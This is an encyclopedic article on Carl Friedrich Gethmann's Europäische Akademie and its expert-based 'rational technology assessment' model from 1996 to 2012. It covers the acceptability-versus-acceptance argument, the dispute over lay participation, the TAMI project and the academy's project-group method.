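# Carl Friedrich Gethmann's Europäische Akademie and its model of technology assessment, 1996–2012

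## The academy, its director and its book series

Technology assessment (TA) is research and advice on the consequences of a technology, intended to inform public and political decisions. From 1996 a small institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, a spa town in the German state of Rheinland-Pfalz, practised its own form of TA, called rational technology assessment (*Rationale Technikfolgenbeurteilung*). The Europäische Akademie zur Erforschung von Folgen wissenschaftlich-technischer Entwicklungen (European academy for the study of the consequences of scientific and technological developments) brought together up to about ten experts from different disciplines, who signed one joint report with recommendations. Lay people and interest groups had no part in writing it. The philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann directed the academy from 1 April 1996 to 29 February 2012.

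### Technology assessment before 1996

Technology assessment (TA) began as a field in Washington in 1972, when the US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to get "competent, unbiased information" about the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology. The OTA kept assessment separate from decision-making. According to John Gibbons, one of its directors, TA gives "no recommendations concerning what should be done" but supplies information on what could be done. Congress closed the office in 1995.

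Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas call this the classical approach, in a volume on European TA published by the Europäische Akademie (2004). They write that it was motivated by the hope of finding something like laws of progress, which a state could use to steer technical development. That hope was not fulfilled. In their view, the division of labour between neutral advisers and the politicians who decide also failed, because someone has to turn a political problem into a research programme, settle what counts as relevant and choose the criteria for judging the results, and each of these steps involves values.

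One option was to leave the value judgements to society. In participatory technology assessment, affected people, interest groups or lay citizens help produce the result; Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland took it furthest. The same 2004 volume describes a Danish example from 1989, when the Danish Board of Technology recruited fifteen citizens through a newspaper advertisement and asked them how society should use the growing knowledge of human genes. The panel spent two weekends drawing up questions, put them to fifteen experts at a three-day conference, and wrote its answers during the second day and night. It warned that employers and insurers might discriminate on the basis of genetic tests. Parliament passed a law on the use of health information in 1995, and its members referred to the conference during the negotiations.

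German researchers in technology assessment (TA) had started from systems analysis in the 1970s and were still arguing about method in the 1990s. In 1991 the German Association of Engineers (VDI) proposed an octagon of values for judging technology, including economic efficiency, safety, health and environmental quality. The number of TA institutions had also grown. Baden-Württemberg had its own TA academy in Stuttgart. The Bundestag has drawn on a TA office, the TAB, since 1990, according to the institutional history of ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that runs the office.

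An early TAB study illustrates how expert assessment could influence policy when a parliament had asked for it. In 1991 a Bundestag committee commissioned the TAB to examine Sänger, a planned reusable space transport system. The TAB set out three options. In January 1993 the committee unanimously recommended the third, which was to reduce work on Sänger and compare it systematically with other reusable systems. The plenary agreed in March. When asked in 1996, the government said it had cut back the Sänger work and was restructuring the programme accordingly.

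### A company with two owners

The Europäische Akademie has existed since 11 March 1996, according to the local district's yearbook, the Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler (2008). It was a non-profit limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the state of Rheinland-Pfalz and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a national research organisation. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research provided project funding.

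The DLR, the aerospace centre that co-owned the academy, had already published work by its director, the philosopher Gethmann. This was a 1993 study of the consequences of crewed space flight, written with the philosopher Peter Janich and H. Sax and issued under the DLR's previous name.

The owners appointed a scientific advisory board, which helped the academy work out its aims and projects and evaluate the results. The members of the current working groups together formed a council, the *Kollegium*, where they could discuss each other's subjects. In its 2004 self-description, the Europäische Akademie addressed its reports to the sciences concerned, to political authorities in Europe and to the public. It wanted to supply "orientational knowledge" as well as specialised information, and to change how scientists understood their own responsibility. Project groups were normally limited to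 scientists, but according to the same text, the academy could in specific cases appoint people from other areas of society, such as industry.

Gethmann came to the post from the philosophy of language and logic. He took his doctorate at Bochum in 1971 with a thesis on method in Heidegger's philosophy, and qualified as a professor at Konstanz in 1978 with *Protologik*, a study of the discourses in which people justify their assertions. He had taught in Essen since the late 1960s and accepted a full chair there in 1991. His curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf* (Gethmann 2025), also lists work outside the university. He was managing partner of a company that made insulation materials from 1985 to 1992, turned down a seat on the board of the Stuttgart TA academy in 1990, and headed the TA department of the Institute for Science and Ethics in Bonn from 1993.

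Gethmann was both director and managing director in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, responsible for the research programme and the company. He kept his chair in Essen throughout. He also sat on the technology advisory council of Rheinland-Pfalz from 1999 to 2002 and on its successor from 2009 to 2012, which gave him a second connection to the state, one of the academy's owners.

Much of what is known about the academy's place among TA institutes comes from Decker, an insider who led its robotics project and the European project behind the 2004 volume. He had moved to ITAS by the time he wrote his fullest account, *Angewandte interdisziplinäre Forschung in der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Decker 2007), but the academy published it, and in the preface he thanks Gethmann for his trust. Decker classes the academy as a free research institution that gave policy advice. It chose its own topics, with the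 advisory board involved.

That freedom had a drawback, which Decker explains by comparing the academy with parliamentary offices such as the TAB. A parliamentary office answers a question from a client that already thinks the subject important, so its answer has a better chance of influencing a decision. An institute without such a client must first work out why anyone should attend to the subject now, and to some extent has to create the demand for its own study. Its recommendations are also more likely to miss what politicians currently need to know. The academy's robotics project was in this position, since by Decker's account German politicians were not debating robots at all in the mid-1990s.

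In exchange, a free institute can choose its own methods and the length of its projects. It can respond to a public debate as it arises and even take sides, whereas a parliamentary office would normally consult its client before commenting publicly. Decker's comparison covers non-parliamentary institutes in general and does not measure how the academy's own recommendations fared.

The academy gave up part of this freedom by committing itself to working only through project groups. Decker concludes that an institute with one method will sometimes have to decide that even an urgent subject does not suit it. Rational technology assessment narrowed the choice of topics further, because it dealt with whether people could reasonably be expected to accept a technology and excluded surveys of whether they did.

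### The grey series and the Springer series

The academy published its work in two places. One was the *Graue Reihe* (grey series), which it produced itself. The series consisted of working papers and documentation by the academy's staff and guests, printed as manuscripts at irregular intervals and sent out on written request. Volume 1, Gethmann and Armin Grunwald's overview of technology assessment concepts, appeared in September 1996, five months after Gethmann took office. Volume 50, on the social questions raised by "ambient intelligence", appeared in September 2010.

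The more visible line was a book series with the scientific publisher Springer, *Wissenschaftsethik und Technikfolgenbeurteilung*, now *Ethics of Science and Technology Assessment*. It carried the final reports of the project groups and works on the foundations of TA. Gethmann (2024), in *Veröffentlichungen*, lists both series volume by volume, and from the two lists one can follow a subject from one to the other:

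| Subject | Early paper in the *Graue Reihe* | Springer volume | Later versions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate prediction and precaution | July 1997 | 2002 | Summary in the *Graue Reihe*, June 2002 |
| Transplants from animals to humans | July 1997 | 2000 | None listed |
| Sustainable energy | July 2001 | 2002 | Summary in the *Graue Reihe*, February 2003; full translation, 2005 |

The climate study grew from a 1997 paper by Stephan Lingner and Gethmann into a book by nine authors. Besides preliminary work, the *Graue Reihe* included English summaries of finished reports, a collection of materials from the robotics project, a survey of philosophy in Russia and Decker's 2007 account, which he had submitted to the University of Freiburg for his *Habilitation*, the German qualification for a professorship.

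The Springer series opened with *Rationale Technikfolgenbeurteilung. Konzeption und methodische Grundlagen*, edited by Grunwald, which set out the concept and methods of the academy's model. The book is usually dated 1999. Gethmann's publication list gives 1998, but his curriculum vitae dates his editorship from 1999, and the catalogue entry in Springer Professional's *Ethics of Science and Technology Assessment* (2015) also gives 1999 as the year the series began. Volume 2 dealt with ethics in the design of technology and volume 11 with interdisciplinary work in technology assessment.

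The project reports covered a wide range of subjects but leaned towards medicine, genetics, energy and the environment. *Humangenetische Diagnostik* (2000) dealt with genetic testing in humans, and *Nanotechnology* (2006) with nanoscale materials and devices. *Leben mit Lärm?* (2006) covered the regulation of traffic noise, and *Intervening in the Brain* (2007) examined the consequences of brain interventions for the psyche and society. Gethmann co-wrote *Radioactive Waste* (2011) with six others.

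The share of volumes in English rose over the first thirty numbers of the series and then fell. Three of the first ten volumes are in English, five of the next ten, and eight of the nine that appeared with numbers 21 to 30 (one was never published). Five of the volumes from 31 to 40 are in German, including one on the regulation of electricity networks and one on sustainability and justice as subjects for schools. The academy recruited its experts from across Europe and wanted European readers, which would explain the use of English for the broader topics. English would have made little sense for the book on sustainability and justice, which was meant for German teachers.

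### After 2012

Gethmann moved to the University of Siegen on 1 March 2012 as professor of the ethics of science. On 27 March 2013 the two shareholders appointed Petra Ahrweiler, a professor of technology and innovation management, as director and managing director, as the Europäische Akademie announced in *Neue Leitung an Europäischer Akademie Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler GmbH* (2013). Her post also came with a chair, but in the social sciences at the University of Mainz.

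In June 2014, the academy was renamed EA European Academy of Technology and Innovation Assessment GmbH. In the English announcement (EA European Academy, 2014), Ahrweiler attributed the new name to the institute's new research on innovation and its work with partners from all over the world. In the German version (EA European Academy, 2014), she explicitly described a change of direction in the content of the work.

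The academy remained part of the TA community. It was still an institution of Rheinland-Pfalz and the DLR in 2016, according to its twentieth-anniversary report, *20 Jahre Forschung zu Technikfolgenabschätzung und Innovation* (EA European Academy 2016). That year it organised a conference of the German-speaking TA network, which opened with the anniversary ceremony in Bonn on 16 November. In *„Grand Challenges“ meistern*, Decker, Lindner and colleagues (2018) count 150 guests and 45 talks, and they thank the DLR and other sponsors, without whose grants the academy could not have paid for a conference of that size. Gethmann contributed the first paper after their introduction. By then, the Stuttgart academy, whose board he had once declined to join, no longer existed (ITAS 2025).

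Since March 2019 the institute has been called IQIB, short for *Institut für qualifizierende Innovationsforschung und -beratung* (Institute for Qualifying Innovation Research and Consulting). Gethmann returned to chair a working group on digital work in research from June 2018 to December 2020. In September 2025 IQIB opened new premises in the town's historic thermal baths. The DLR describes IQIB as a subsidiary in *ZKI Supports IQIB Opening Ceremony* (2025). According to the DKKV, a German association for disaster prevention, visitors to the opening could see training courses for smart-city managers and AI-supported data systems for disaster management. The DKKV also lists technology assessment among IQIB's research fields, along with innovation dynamics and systems analysis.

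The Springer series continued after both changes of name. Other editors were responsible for volumes 41 to 45. Gethmann lists volumes 46 to 53 among those he edited, including one on artificial intelligence in research and his own *Konstruktive Ethik* (2023), and notes a new editorship from volume 54. The publisher's page for *Ethics of Science and Technology Assessment* now names as series editor Michael Quante, a philosopher who co-wrote a 2006 academy volume on social policy in Europe. The latest title there is *Energieverantwortung* (2024), on responsibility for energy, with Quante as one of four editors. The series now aims to cover science and technology studies broadly and is open to textbooks for graduate students. Springer Professional still includes the academy's original full name in the subtitle.

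## Acceptability instead of acceptance: the argument for rational technology assessment

The academy had a theoretical reason for ignoring opinion surveys and keeping lay people out of its project groups. Gethmann set it out in "Rational technology assessment", the opening essay of the 1999 founding volume. A shortened English translation appears in *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025), a collection of German writings on TA from the 1980s and 1990s.

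According to Gethmann, most TA institutes kept to the OTA's division of labour and left value judgements to politics. He attributed this to a view, going back to Max Weber, that norms have no place in science because nobody can justify them in a way that binds everyone. Philosophers who wrote about the ethics of technology did make value judgements, but often not in a form practitioners could use. Gethmann wanted rational technology assessment to describe consequences and judge them, both to scientific standards.

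### Rational, assessment, consequence

Gethmann's essay narrowly defines three terms in the model's German name, *Rationale Technikfolgenbeurteilung*. "Rational" refers to the duty to give reasons for both statements and actions. An action is rational precisely when the person acting follows an orientation that is demonstrably "reasonable or justifiable for everyone". A reason that convinces only the members of one church, profession or party does not meet this standard.

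"Assessment" (*Beurteilung*) means a process of clarification whose rules themselves need justification. Gethmann contrasts it with evaluation, which measures a technology against a set of substantive values, such as the German engineers' octagon of values. An assessment may contain both factual findings and recommendations.

Gethmann defines "consequence" using a distinction from the philosophy of action between an action's result and its consequences. The result of building a factory is that a factory stands on the site. The consequences are what happens because of that, such as production. Intended consequences are purposes, and unintended ones are side effects. Someone assessing the factory therefore has to ask whether its purpose can be justified, as well as what side effects it might have, such as emissions.

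Gethmann also uses "technique" broadly, for procedures as well as devices. Surgeons and violinists have techniques, and a dog breeder makes artefacts for a purpose, as a mechanical engineer does. He adds that this does not make it permissible to treat a dog like a machine. Research and development are procedures too, so on this view one cannot assess a technology without assessing the science behind it. Gethmann wanted assessment to begin as early as possible, while society could still change direction cheaply. Abandoning a large project late leaves "investment ruins" and damages the legitimacy of the policy.

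### One case, two questions

Acceptance is whether people actually accept a technology. Surveys, sales and protests are evidence of it. Acceptability is whether people can reasonably be expected to accept a technology in the general interest. In judging acceptability, Gethmann gives special weight to distributive justice, the fair sharing of opportunities and risks.

Suppose a government wants to store radioactive waste beneath a rural district, and four out of five residents object in a survey. Acceptance is low, but to judge acceptability, one would have to ask who used the electricity, whether the rock is safer than at other possible sites, and whether the rest of the country could share the burden or compensate the district. If the answers provide reasons that the residents could also follow, the site may be acceptable even though most of them do not accept it.

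Now suppose the government offers every household money and support rises to 80 per cent, while geologists discover that groundwater flows through the site. Acceptance is high, but there are strong reasons against the site's acceptability. Later generations would bear much of the risk, and the survey could not include them.

Gethmann writes that acceptability "can only be determined procedurally", and he offers no formula or threshold for it. The choice of procedure and participants is therefore decisive.

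### The argument in four steps

The case for the academy's way of working has four steps:

1. Conflicts over technology arise mainly because the people affected hold different moral views.
2. The fact that people accept something does not justify it.
3. Ethics can test moral claims by reasons that hold for everyone.
4. Experts should therefore judge acceptability, and participation is not part of the method.

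In the essay, Gethmann commits himself to the first three steps but does not argue for the fourth, excluding lay people. He comes closest when he describes transdisciplinarity, the work that links science with the society around it, as primarily a "cognitive achievement" and not a "social event". The academy went further in practice, and most of the later dispute was about the fourth step.

Gethmann separates conflicts over technology from disagreements about facts. His colleague Grunwald makes the same point in *Technology assessment* (2025), where he writes that people who argue about data protection, the residual risk of nuclear power or human cloning are also arguing about what kind of society they want to live in.

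One can object that many of these conflicts come from ignorance. Abels and Bora, a political scientist and a sociologist, point out in *Ethics and Public Participation in Technology Assessment* that with some technologies nobody can even say what is still unknown, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer. Grunwald answers a similar objection from the sociologist Gotthard Bechmann. He argues that uncertainty makes ethics more necessary, because imposing a risk on others is itself morally contentious. He adds that people can debate the purpose of crewed space flight without forecasting its effects. He concedes that if consequences were completely unpredictable, no approach to shaping technology would help. His reply shows that moral questions remain under uncertainty, but it does less to support the authority of experts, whose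 advantage over other people shrinks when nobody knows which knowledge is missing.

Grunwald argues the second step more fully. Anyone who wants to steer technology needs to know the present situation, the available means and the direction to take. A survey of attitudes adds to knowledge of the situation, but anyone who also uses it to set the direction infers what ought to be from what is, and so confuses acceptance with acceptability. Grunwald agrees that politicians need to know which values people actually hold if they want to carry out a policy.

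Abels and Bora cite recent German protests against the railway project Stuttgart 21, power lines and carbon dioxide pipelines as evidence that lawful procedures do not guarantee political acceptance. These cases leave the distinction between acceptability and acceptance intact, because a government can fail to build a power line that is justified. A greater difficulty is that the argument for acceptability is much weaker against discussion than against opinion polls. Abels and Bora explain that theorists of deliberative democracy assume people form and change their interests through public argument. The Danish citizens' panel of 1989, for example, gave a considered judgement with reasons, so one cannot dismiss it as mere acceptance.

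The third step depends on a distinction between morals and ethics. Morals are the rules a person or group actually follows. Ethics examines whether a rule can be valid for people outside the group that follows it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that ethics could help in a modern society, because he thought moral talk touches people's self-esteem and therefore hardens conflicts. Grunwald replies that Luhmann expects ethics to hold society together, when it only needs to help settle particular conflicts. Ethics would be unnecessary if everyone shared the same morality.

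The model addresses Weber's doubt about whether any norm can bind everyone by starting from an agreement, so nobody has to prove an ultimate principle. According to Decker, participants first settle what they must presuppose in order to argue with each other at all, and they reason from this "prediscursive" agreement. That is a workable basis for a small group of academics, but the claim to have found reasons "for everyone" depends on whether people outside the group share the same starting points.

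### The dispute over participation

Skorupinski and Ott took the position furthest from the academy's. They argued in 2000 that TA necessarily implies participation, and that participation means including lay people. They relied on discourse ethics, in which a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a free discussion. Grunwald (2000), in *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung*, replied that their thesis was consistent with discourse ethics but that they had not thought it through as a theory of society. In his view, the need for participation depends on context. Participation is most useful when people are strongly affected, when the subject is close to their everyday lives and when norms conflict. Decisions about where to build something meet all three conditions. Grunwald cites Gethmann for the point that national or international regulation often does not.

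The condition about conflicting norms is awkward for rational technology assessment. If Gethmann is right that conflicts over technology are essentially moral, nearly all of them meet at least this condition for participation.

Gethmann (2002) raised his own reservations as "some critical questions" in *Participatory technology assessment*. Grunwald had already credited him in 2000 with the point that participatory procedures do not create legitimacy by themselves. Even if all members of a citizens' panel consider its consensus fair, people outside the panel have no automatic reason to accept it. Grunwald therefore requires that those affected accept the procedure, including how panel members are chosen, and that the procedure have a defined place in formal decision-making. Otherwise the panel looks powerless next to parliament and makes parliament look remote from citizens.

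Grunwald also notes that expert groups face the same gap between participants and non-participants. Ten professors do not represent the public any more than fifteen citizens do. The problem of representation is therefore a reason for both kinds of group to be modest, and it cannot justify preferring experts.

A better reason for that preference is the quality of the arguments. In the Europäische Akademie's 2004 volume, Decker and Ladikas report doubts about whether scientific and participatory work can be combined without weakening the science. On this view, sound recommendations require close collaboration between disciplines under strict quality control. Decker adds in 2007 that scientists should speak as "the voice of science" in a public controversy only after agreeing among themselves. He is surprised that TA practitioners call expert knowledge indispensable yet have devoted almost all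 their work on methods to involving non-experts.

Decker also holds that readers must be able to trace a recommendation back through the arguments that support it. Negotiation differs most from the academy's method on this point. If an environmental group gives up one demand in return for a concession on another, the compromise may be stable and fair. But its terms reflect what each side was willing to trade, so a reader who wants to know whether a particular clause is justified has no premises to check.

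However, the contrast applies only to some participatory procedures. Grunwald wrote in 2000 that specialists had not settled whether participants in such procedures argue or bargain. The Danish panel gave reasons in its report, and readers can examine them as they would an expert's. Experts can also agree on vague wording because they all want to sign. Whether readers can trace a result back to its premises depends more on how a group works and what it writes down than on who belongs to it.

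Abels and Bora raise a different objection, about the kinds of question TA must answer. They assign "What can we do?" to science, "What should we do?" to law and ethics, and "What do we want to do?" to politics. A group of scientists, lawyers and philosophers covers only the first two. In Gethmann's defence, he offered advice and left the decision to political bodies. But he also included a technology's purposes in the assessment, and whether a purpose is worth pursuing is hard to separate from what people want.

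Abels and Bora describe seven models of participatory TA, from dialogues between interest groups to procedures with ordinary citizens, and find that participation does not automatically improve decisions. It can make communication more complex, and most of the procedures lack a fixed place in representative democracy. Because ethical debates easily turn into conflicts, they call participatory TA "an unpredictable tool with limited possibilities".

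### Who decides what is relevant

The strongest case for including outsiders, made partly within the academy's own circle, concerns the start of a project, when someone has to turn a public problem into a research question. Decker reports Grunwald's view that participation is a duty at this point. The problem arises outside science, so scientific standards alone cannot show that the researchers have described it properly. Decker agrees that even very good later work can hardly make up for mistakes about relevance. At the academy, though, the staff defined the question in the preliminary project and the scientific advisory board reviewed it.

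Cochlear implants for deaf children illustrate the danger. The implant turns sound into electrical signals and passes them to the auditory nerve. From a medical point of view, one would judge it by how well a child hears and speaks, the risks of surgery, and the cost. But many deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language, and do not regard deafness as a defect. They ask how the implant will affect a child's place in that community and the future of sign language. The two sides can agree on the results of every hearing test and still disagree about which facts belong in the assessment.

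Health researchers have studied this case with a method called interactive technology assessment, which draws on the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. They interview everyone with a stake, pass each person's concerns anonymously to the others for a response, and repeat the cycle. They aim to find out where people agree and disagree, and to base recommendations on that. The method depends heavily on the interviewer's skill in winning trust.

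A group of surgeons, hearing specialists and economists could produce a flawless argument about implants without considering sign language. If deaf people had taken part, the group would have had to address it and might have reached a different recommendation. A defender of Gethmann's model can correctly reply that a reason is valid whoever gives it, and add that a well-chosen linguist or philosopher could have raised the same point. But whoever chose the disciplines would have needed to know already that the point mattered. The case therefore supports consulting deaf people when the question is being framed, but it does not show that they must also sign the final report.

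### TAMI: a shared definition

The academy had to discuss these differences with its critics in the project Technology Assessment in Europe: Between Method and Impact (TAMI), which the European Commission funded and the academy organised over about two years. The project's twelve members included the Danish Board of Technology, the Dutch Rathenau Institute and the Swiss TA centre, all of which had experience with participatory methods. The British parliamentary TA office and a committee of the European Parliament were also members.

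The members formed two groups, one on methods and the other on the impact of TA on policy. According to the Europäische Akademie's 2004 volume, the groups first worked separately and then examined each other's results. The methods group needed a common definition before it could start, because TA had changed so much since the 1970s that its first practitioners might not have recognised it.

The group agreed to define TA as "a scientific, interactive and communicative process" that aims to help the public and politicians form opinions on the social aspects of science and technology. Decker stresses that TA on this definition contributes to opinion and leaves the decisions to others. Both camps could accept the definition because "scientific" protected what mattered most to the academy and "interactive" allowed for citizens' panels. The definition does not require lay people to take part and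 does not mention acceptability.

TAMI turned the dispute into a question of project design. It proposed that practitioners analyse the situation, define their goals and then choose from a "toolbox" of scientific, interactive and communicative methods. This was a compromise for an academy that had committed itself to a single method. In his foreword, Gethmann wrote that the most important result was the recognition that the core of any TA must be "a sound scientific understanding of the relevant phenomena". He ranked communication second, though he admitted that TA practitioners had neglected it for many years.

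Grunwald later tied TA more closely to democratic participation. Delvenne and Parotte, in *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, quote a 2019 interview in which he said that "TA is obliged to democracy". He meant the "strong" democracy of the political theorist Benjamin Barber, in which citizens take an active part in politics, or the deliberative democracy of Habermas.

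## How a project group worked

The academy used only one of the methods in TAMI's toolbox, a structured discussion among experts that it called the project group principle (*Projektgruppenprinzip*). Decker described it in 2007, drawing on three projects he had led there and using the one on robotics as his main example. His text mixes description of what groups did with advice on what they should do.

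### What the academy meant by transdisciplinary

Work is multidisciplinary when researchers from several disciplines study the same subject but don't explain how their results are related. A report on traffic noise with chapters by an acoustician, a physician and a lawyer is multidisciplinary if each could have written their chapter without meeting the others. In interdisciplinary work, the researchers combine their views into one overall view for a common purpose.

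The meaning of "transdisciplinary" is less settled, and Decker cites a collection of twenty definitions. The philosopher Jürgen Mittelstraß calls research transdisciplinary when it tackles problems from outside science that no single discipline can define or solve. Other definitions also require people from outside science, such as the users of a technology, to take part. The academy called its work transdisciplinary in Mittelstraß's sense because its problems came from public life and it addressed its recommendations to politicians and the public. By the stricter definitions, its work was only interdisciplinary because lay people did not take part.

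Gethmann kept to this usage after he left. In his essay for Quante and Rojek's *Interdisziplinarität in den Geistes- und Gesellschaftswissenschaften* (2019), he writes that transdisciplinary purposes come to the disciplines from outside as tasks, which temporary interdisciplinary working groups carry out. In the conference volume edited by Decker and colleagues, he had argued for relying on scientists because problems such as the world's supply of energy and water call for binding knowledge about what to do, which he thought only the sciences could produce.

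### The preliminary project

In a preliminary project, the academy first broke a public problem down into questions for particular disciplines. For the robotics project, the planners initially listed robotics, economics, law and ethics. After looking more closely at each field, they added artificial intelligence research, because it supplies the programs that control robots, and neuroprosthetics, because engineers were starting to connect artificial limbs to the human nervous system. They also added comparative law because the academy wanted its studies to have a European perspective.

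Decker calls this a dilemma. A group that lacks a relevant discipline produces a less complete analysis and has less authority, but a large group cannot discuss anything intensively. He puts the upper limit at about ten people. The academy therefore ranked the disciplines by their relevance to the question and offered three grades of involvement:

- Full members attended throughout and signed the final report. Artificial intelligence research received a full place.
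- Authors of supplementary studies came to a few meetings, for example to present and discuss their results. The robotics project treated comparative law in this way, because its legal analysis concentrated on liability and a liability expert already had the full place.
- Guests attended one or more meetings on a specific point. This was the solution for neuroprosthetics, since the project was meant to cover robotics in general.

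The ranking of full members above guests affected the report's content, because a guest could supply an argument, but only a full member could refuse to sign the report if the group later dropped that argument.

Each discipline usually had one full member, who therefore also had to present the views of schools of thought other than their own. Decker thinks this is especially hard for younger researchers, whose careers depend on becoming known for their own position. He recommends established scholars, particularly those whom colleagues invite to give keynote lectures or elect to the committees of learned societies. He adds that well-known names bring a study more attention and legitimacy among its readers.

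Seniority alone did not qualify a candidate for a project group. Members had to disclose the basic assumptions of their discipline and let others question them, whereas a professor on a science policy committee may have to defend the discipline's interests. Decker advises explaining this to every candidate beforehand. The selection ended with two or three names for each discipline.

His reason for preferring established scholars is plausible, but he gives no evidence that they represent their opponents fairly. Many of them will have earned their reputations in the controversies they are supposed to describe impartially.

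### About two years of meetings

The project proper began when the academy appointed the members. They first explained how they saw the question from their own disciplines, settled the work programme and agreed on definitions. In the nanotechnology project, the members spent so long discussing what "nanotechnology" should cover that the academy had to turn the definition into a separate sub-project.

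In the middle phase, the members asked each other questions that changed how they wrote. Suppose the group on traffic noise is discussing protection at night. The lawyer wants a limit above which residents can demand soundproofing, but the physician's data show a risk that rises gradually, with no point at which noise suddenly becomes harmful. Each now has to write something they would not have written for colleagues in their own field: the physician works out how much risk would remain at each possible limit, and the lawyer explains what a limit is for and how much risk the law tolerates elsewhere.

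About halfway or two-thirds of the way through the project, the group considered which recommendations to make. The members then revised their chapters again so that each recommendation was supported by a chain of argument linking reasons from several disciplines. For a stricter noise limit at night, the chain might consist of the physician's estimate of the risk, the acoustician's account of what barriers can achieve, the economist's costs and the lawyer's reasons for making the road's owner pay. References in the text would lead from the recommendation to the passages behind it, so that a reader who disagreed could say which link was wrong. In the final reports, the recommendations had their own chapter and usually took ten to fifteen lines each. In the robotics volume, some rest mainly on one discipline and others on four.

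A drawback of this order of work is that readers cannot tell whether the published reasons originally persuaded the group. If a group first drafts a recommendation and then revises its chapters to support it, the published argument shows only that the recommendation can be defended.

### Seed texts and joint authorship

According to Decker, experts were fairly quick to accept an invitation to give a short talk, but hesitated to write for readers from other disciplines. To make writing easier, the academy called the first draft a seed text (*Saattext*), because a seed looks nothing like the finished plant and nobody expected the draft to be final.

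Authors revised their seed texts from meeting to meeting. By the end of a two-year project they had produced a series of drafts, from which one could sometimes tell when a particular argument had entered the text. Some members started writing late, so their first drafts already reflected much of the discussion and changed less afterwards.

The academy relied on joint authorship to get professors to rewrite chapters on their own subjects at the request of people from other fields. Every member of the group signed the whole report, including the chapters on subjects they had never studied, so they had a reason to read their colleagues' drafts closely and ask for changes. They also had to keep revising their own drafts until the others would accept them. Each chapter was still recognizably the work of one discipline, because specialists had to be able to check it by their usual standards.

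Most requests for changes were suggestions. The author decided what to do with them, and the group might repeat a suggestion at the next meeting. Occasionally a change mattered so much to a member that joint authorship depended on it. In one of the academy's projects, joint authorship broke down over such a disagreement. Decker mentions this in a one-line footnote, without identifying the project or saying what the dispute was about.

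Decker gives more space to the opposite danger, that a group that wants everyone to sign its report may avoid the difficult problems within and between its disciplines and produce something superficial. He expects the project leader to notice this early and steer against it, but this is a weak safeguard because the leader also needs a finished report.

### Holding the group to its question

The project leader's other main task was to stop the group from choosing a new subject. Decker thought a united "voice of science" has more influence when the members are more distinguished. But distinguished members are also more likely to set their own research questions, and he gave a group of Nobel laureates as the extreme case.

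Some changes of direction make sense, because a political problem can change or disappear while a group is working on it. But this is unlikely in the first months, and the original question is based on a preliminary project. Decker therefore recommends firm leadership at the start. A group should change course only for reasons as well founded as those in the preliminary project, and only after consulting the advisory board. The leader could also point out that the academy chose the members for the original question, and that a different question might require different people.

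It was hard to replace or add people once the work was under way. Decker writes that a new full member could join without loss only in the first phase. After that, the others had already adapted their texts to each other, and the newcomer's discipline might remain poorly integrated. The academy could still commission an extra study or invite a guest. A group that discovered in its second year that it had overlooked an important discipline would probably have to use one of these options instead of adding a full member.

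Decker points out that participatory procedures have the same difficulty. In the "cooperative discourse", for example, participants first arrange the values at stake in a tree. They can later give a value more or less weight, but if the problem changes substantially, they have to draw up the tree again.

### Four checks

The academy checked the quality of a project at four points:

| Check | Time | Who judged | What they judged |
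|---|---|---|---|
| First review by the advisory board | After the preliminary project | The academy's scientific advisory board, from a written summary | Whether the analysis was comprehensive and the question suited a project group |
| Kick-off meeting | Early, once the group had formed a first opinion | Outside experts, mostly from the members' own disciplines | The draft work programme, which they compared with their own approaches |
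| Midterm meeting | When the group had its first ideas for recommendations | Outside experts from the relevant disciplines | The arguments within each discipline and the exchanges between them |
| Final review by the advisory board | At the end | The scientific advisory board | Whether the reasoning had gaps and met general standards of TA |

In ordinary peer review, two or three specialists check whether a colleague's claims are plausible. Decker argues that this cannot test the links between disciplines. In the noise group, for example, the physician answers a question from the lawyer, and a reviewer who reads only the medical chapter cannot tell whether a more precise question would have produced a more useful answer. The academy therefore brought together the outside experts from all the disciplines at the kick-off and midterm meetings. The project leader had to make sure that the group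 either adopted the experts' arguments or gave good reasons for rejecting them.

Decker estimated that two or three experts from each discipline had examined a project by the end, roughly as in normal peer review. The reviewers at the two meetings were also useful because the group could still change its report at that stage. The advisory board was less independent because it had helped choose the subject and had approved the plan. At the end, it decided whether to accept the result as a study by the academy.

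### The expert dilemma

These checks were also meant to help with the expert dilemma, the problem that almost every expert opinion can be countered with an opposing one. Politicians then do not know which to rely on, and the public loses trust in both. If the preliminary project had found rival camps within a discipline, Decker recommends inviting a "counter-expert" to argue with the group's own member in front of the rest of the group. He does not expect the two to agree, but even an economist who cannot follow a medical dispute in detail can find out how much the recommendations would change if the other side were right.

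Each member is an outsider to the controversies in other fields, and Decker compares this role with that of a citizen on a lay jury. Unlike the citizen, a scientist has practice in judging scientific arguments. Decker admits that the comparison has limits and gives cochlear implants as a counter-example.

Decker states that the procedure does not solve the expert dilemma. The results depend on who becomes a full member and, to a lesser extent, on who attends the kick-off and midterm meetings. Only full members write the report. The project leader can ensure that the group hears an objection, but what happens to it then depends largely on the member from the discipline concerned. A counter-expert's argument could persuade those at the midterm meeting and still barely appear in the book.

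Giving two groups the same question could show how much the appointments matter, but Decker reports no such experiment. He suggests that future research compare the academy's many projects with similar ones at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences.

He also recommends choosing carefully when to use an expert group. It is useful when hard bargaining between interest groups is likely, because people can then see how far the compromise departs from a scientific recommendation. It also suits climate change, where nobody could assemble everyone affected, and some very early technologies, where nobody yet knows who will be affected. He proposes that a participatory procedure could follow the expert group. Citizens could go through the chains of argument, mark where they would have judged relevance differently and add chains the experts missed. This would answer part of the criticism of closed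 expert groups, though the citizens would still start from a question that others had framed.

### The academy's later study of its own method

The academy eventually made interdisciplinary research the subject of a project. A group of eight worked for three years on *Interdisciplinary Research and Trans-disciplinary Validity Claims* by Gethmann, Carrier and colleagues (2014), volume 43 of the academy's Springer series, which appeared in November 2014 with 2015 as its official year. According to the EA European Academy's *New Publication* (2014), the group consisted of experts and practitioners of interdisciplinary research and policy advice. Three of the eight worked at the academy and a fourth was its former director, so this was not an outside evaluation.

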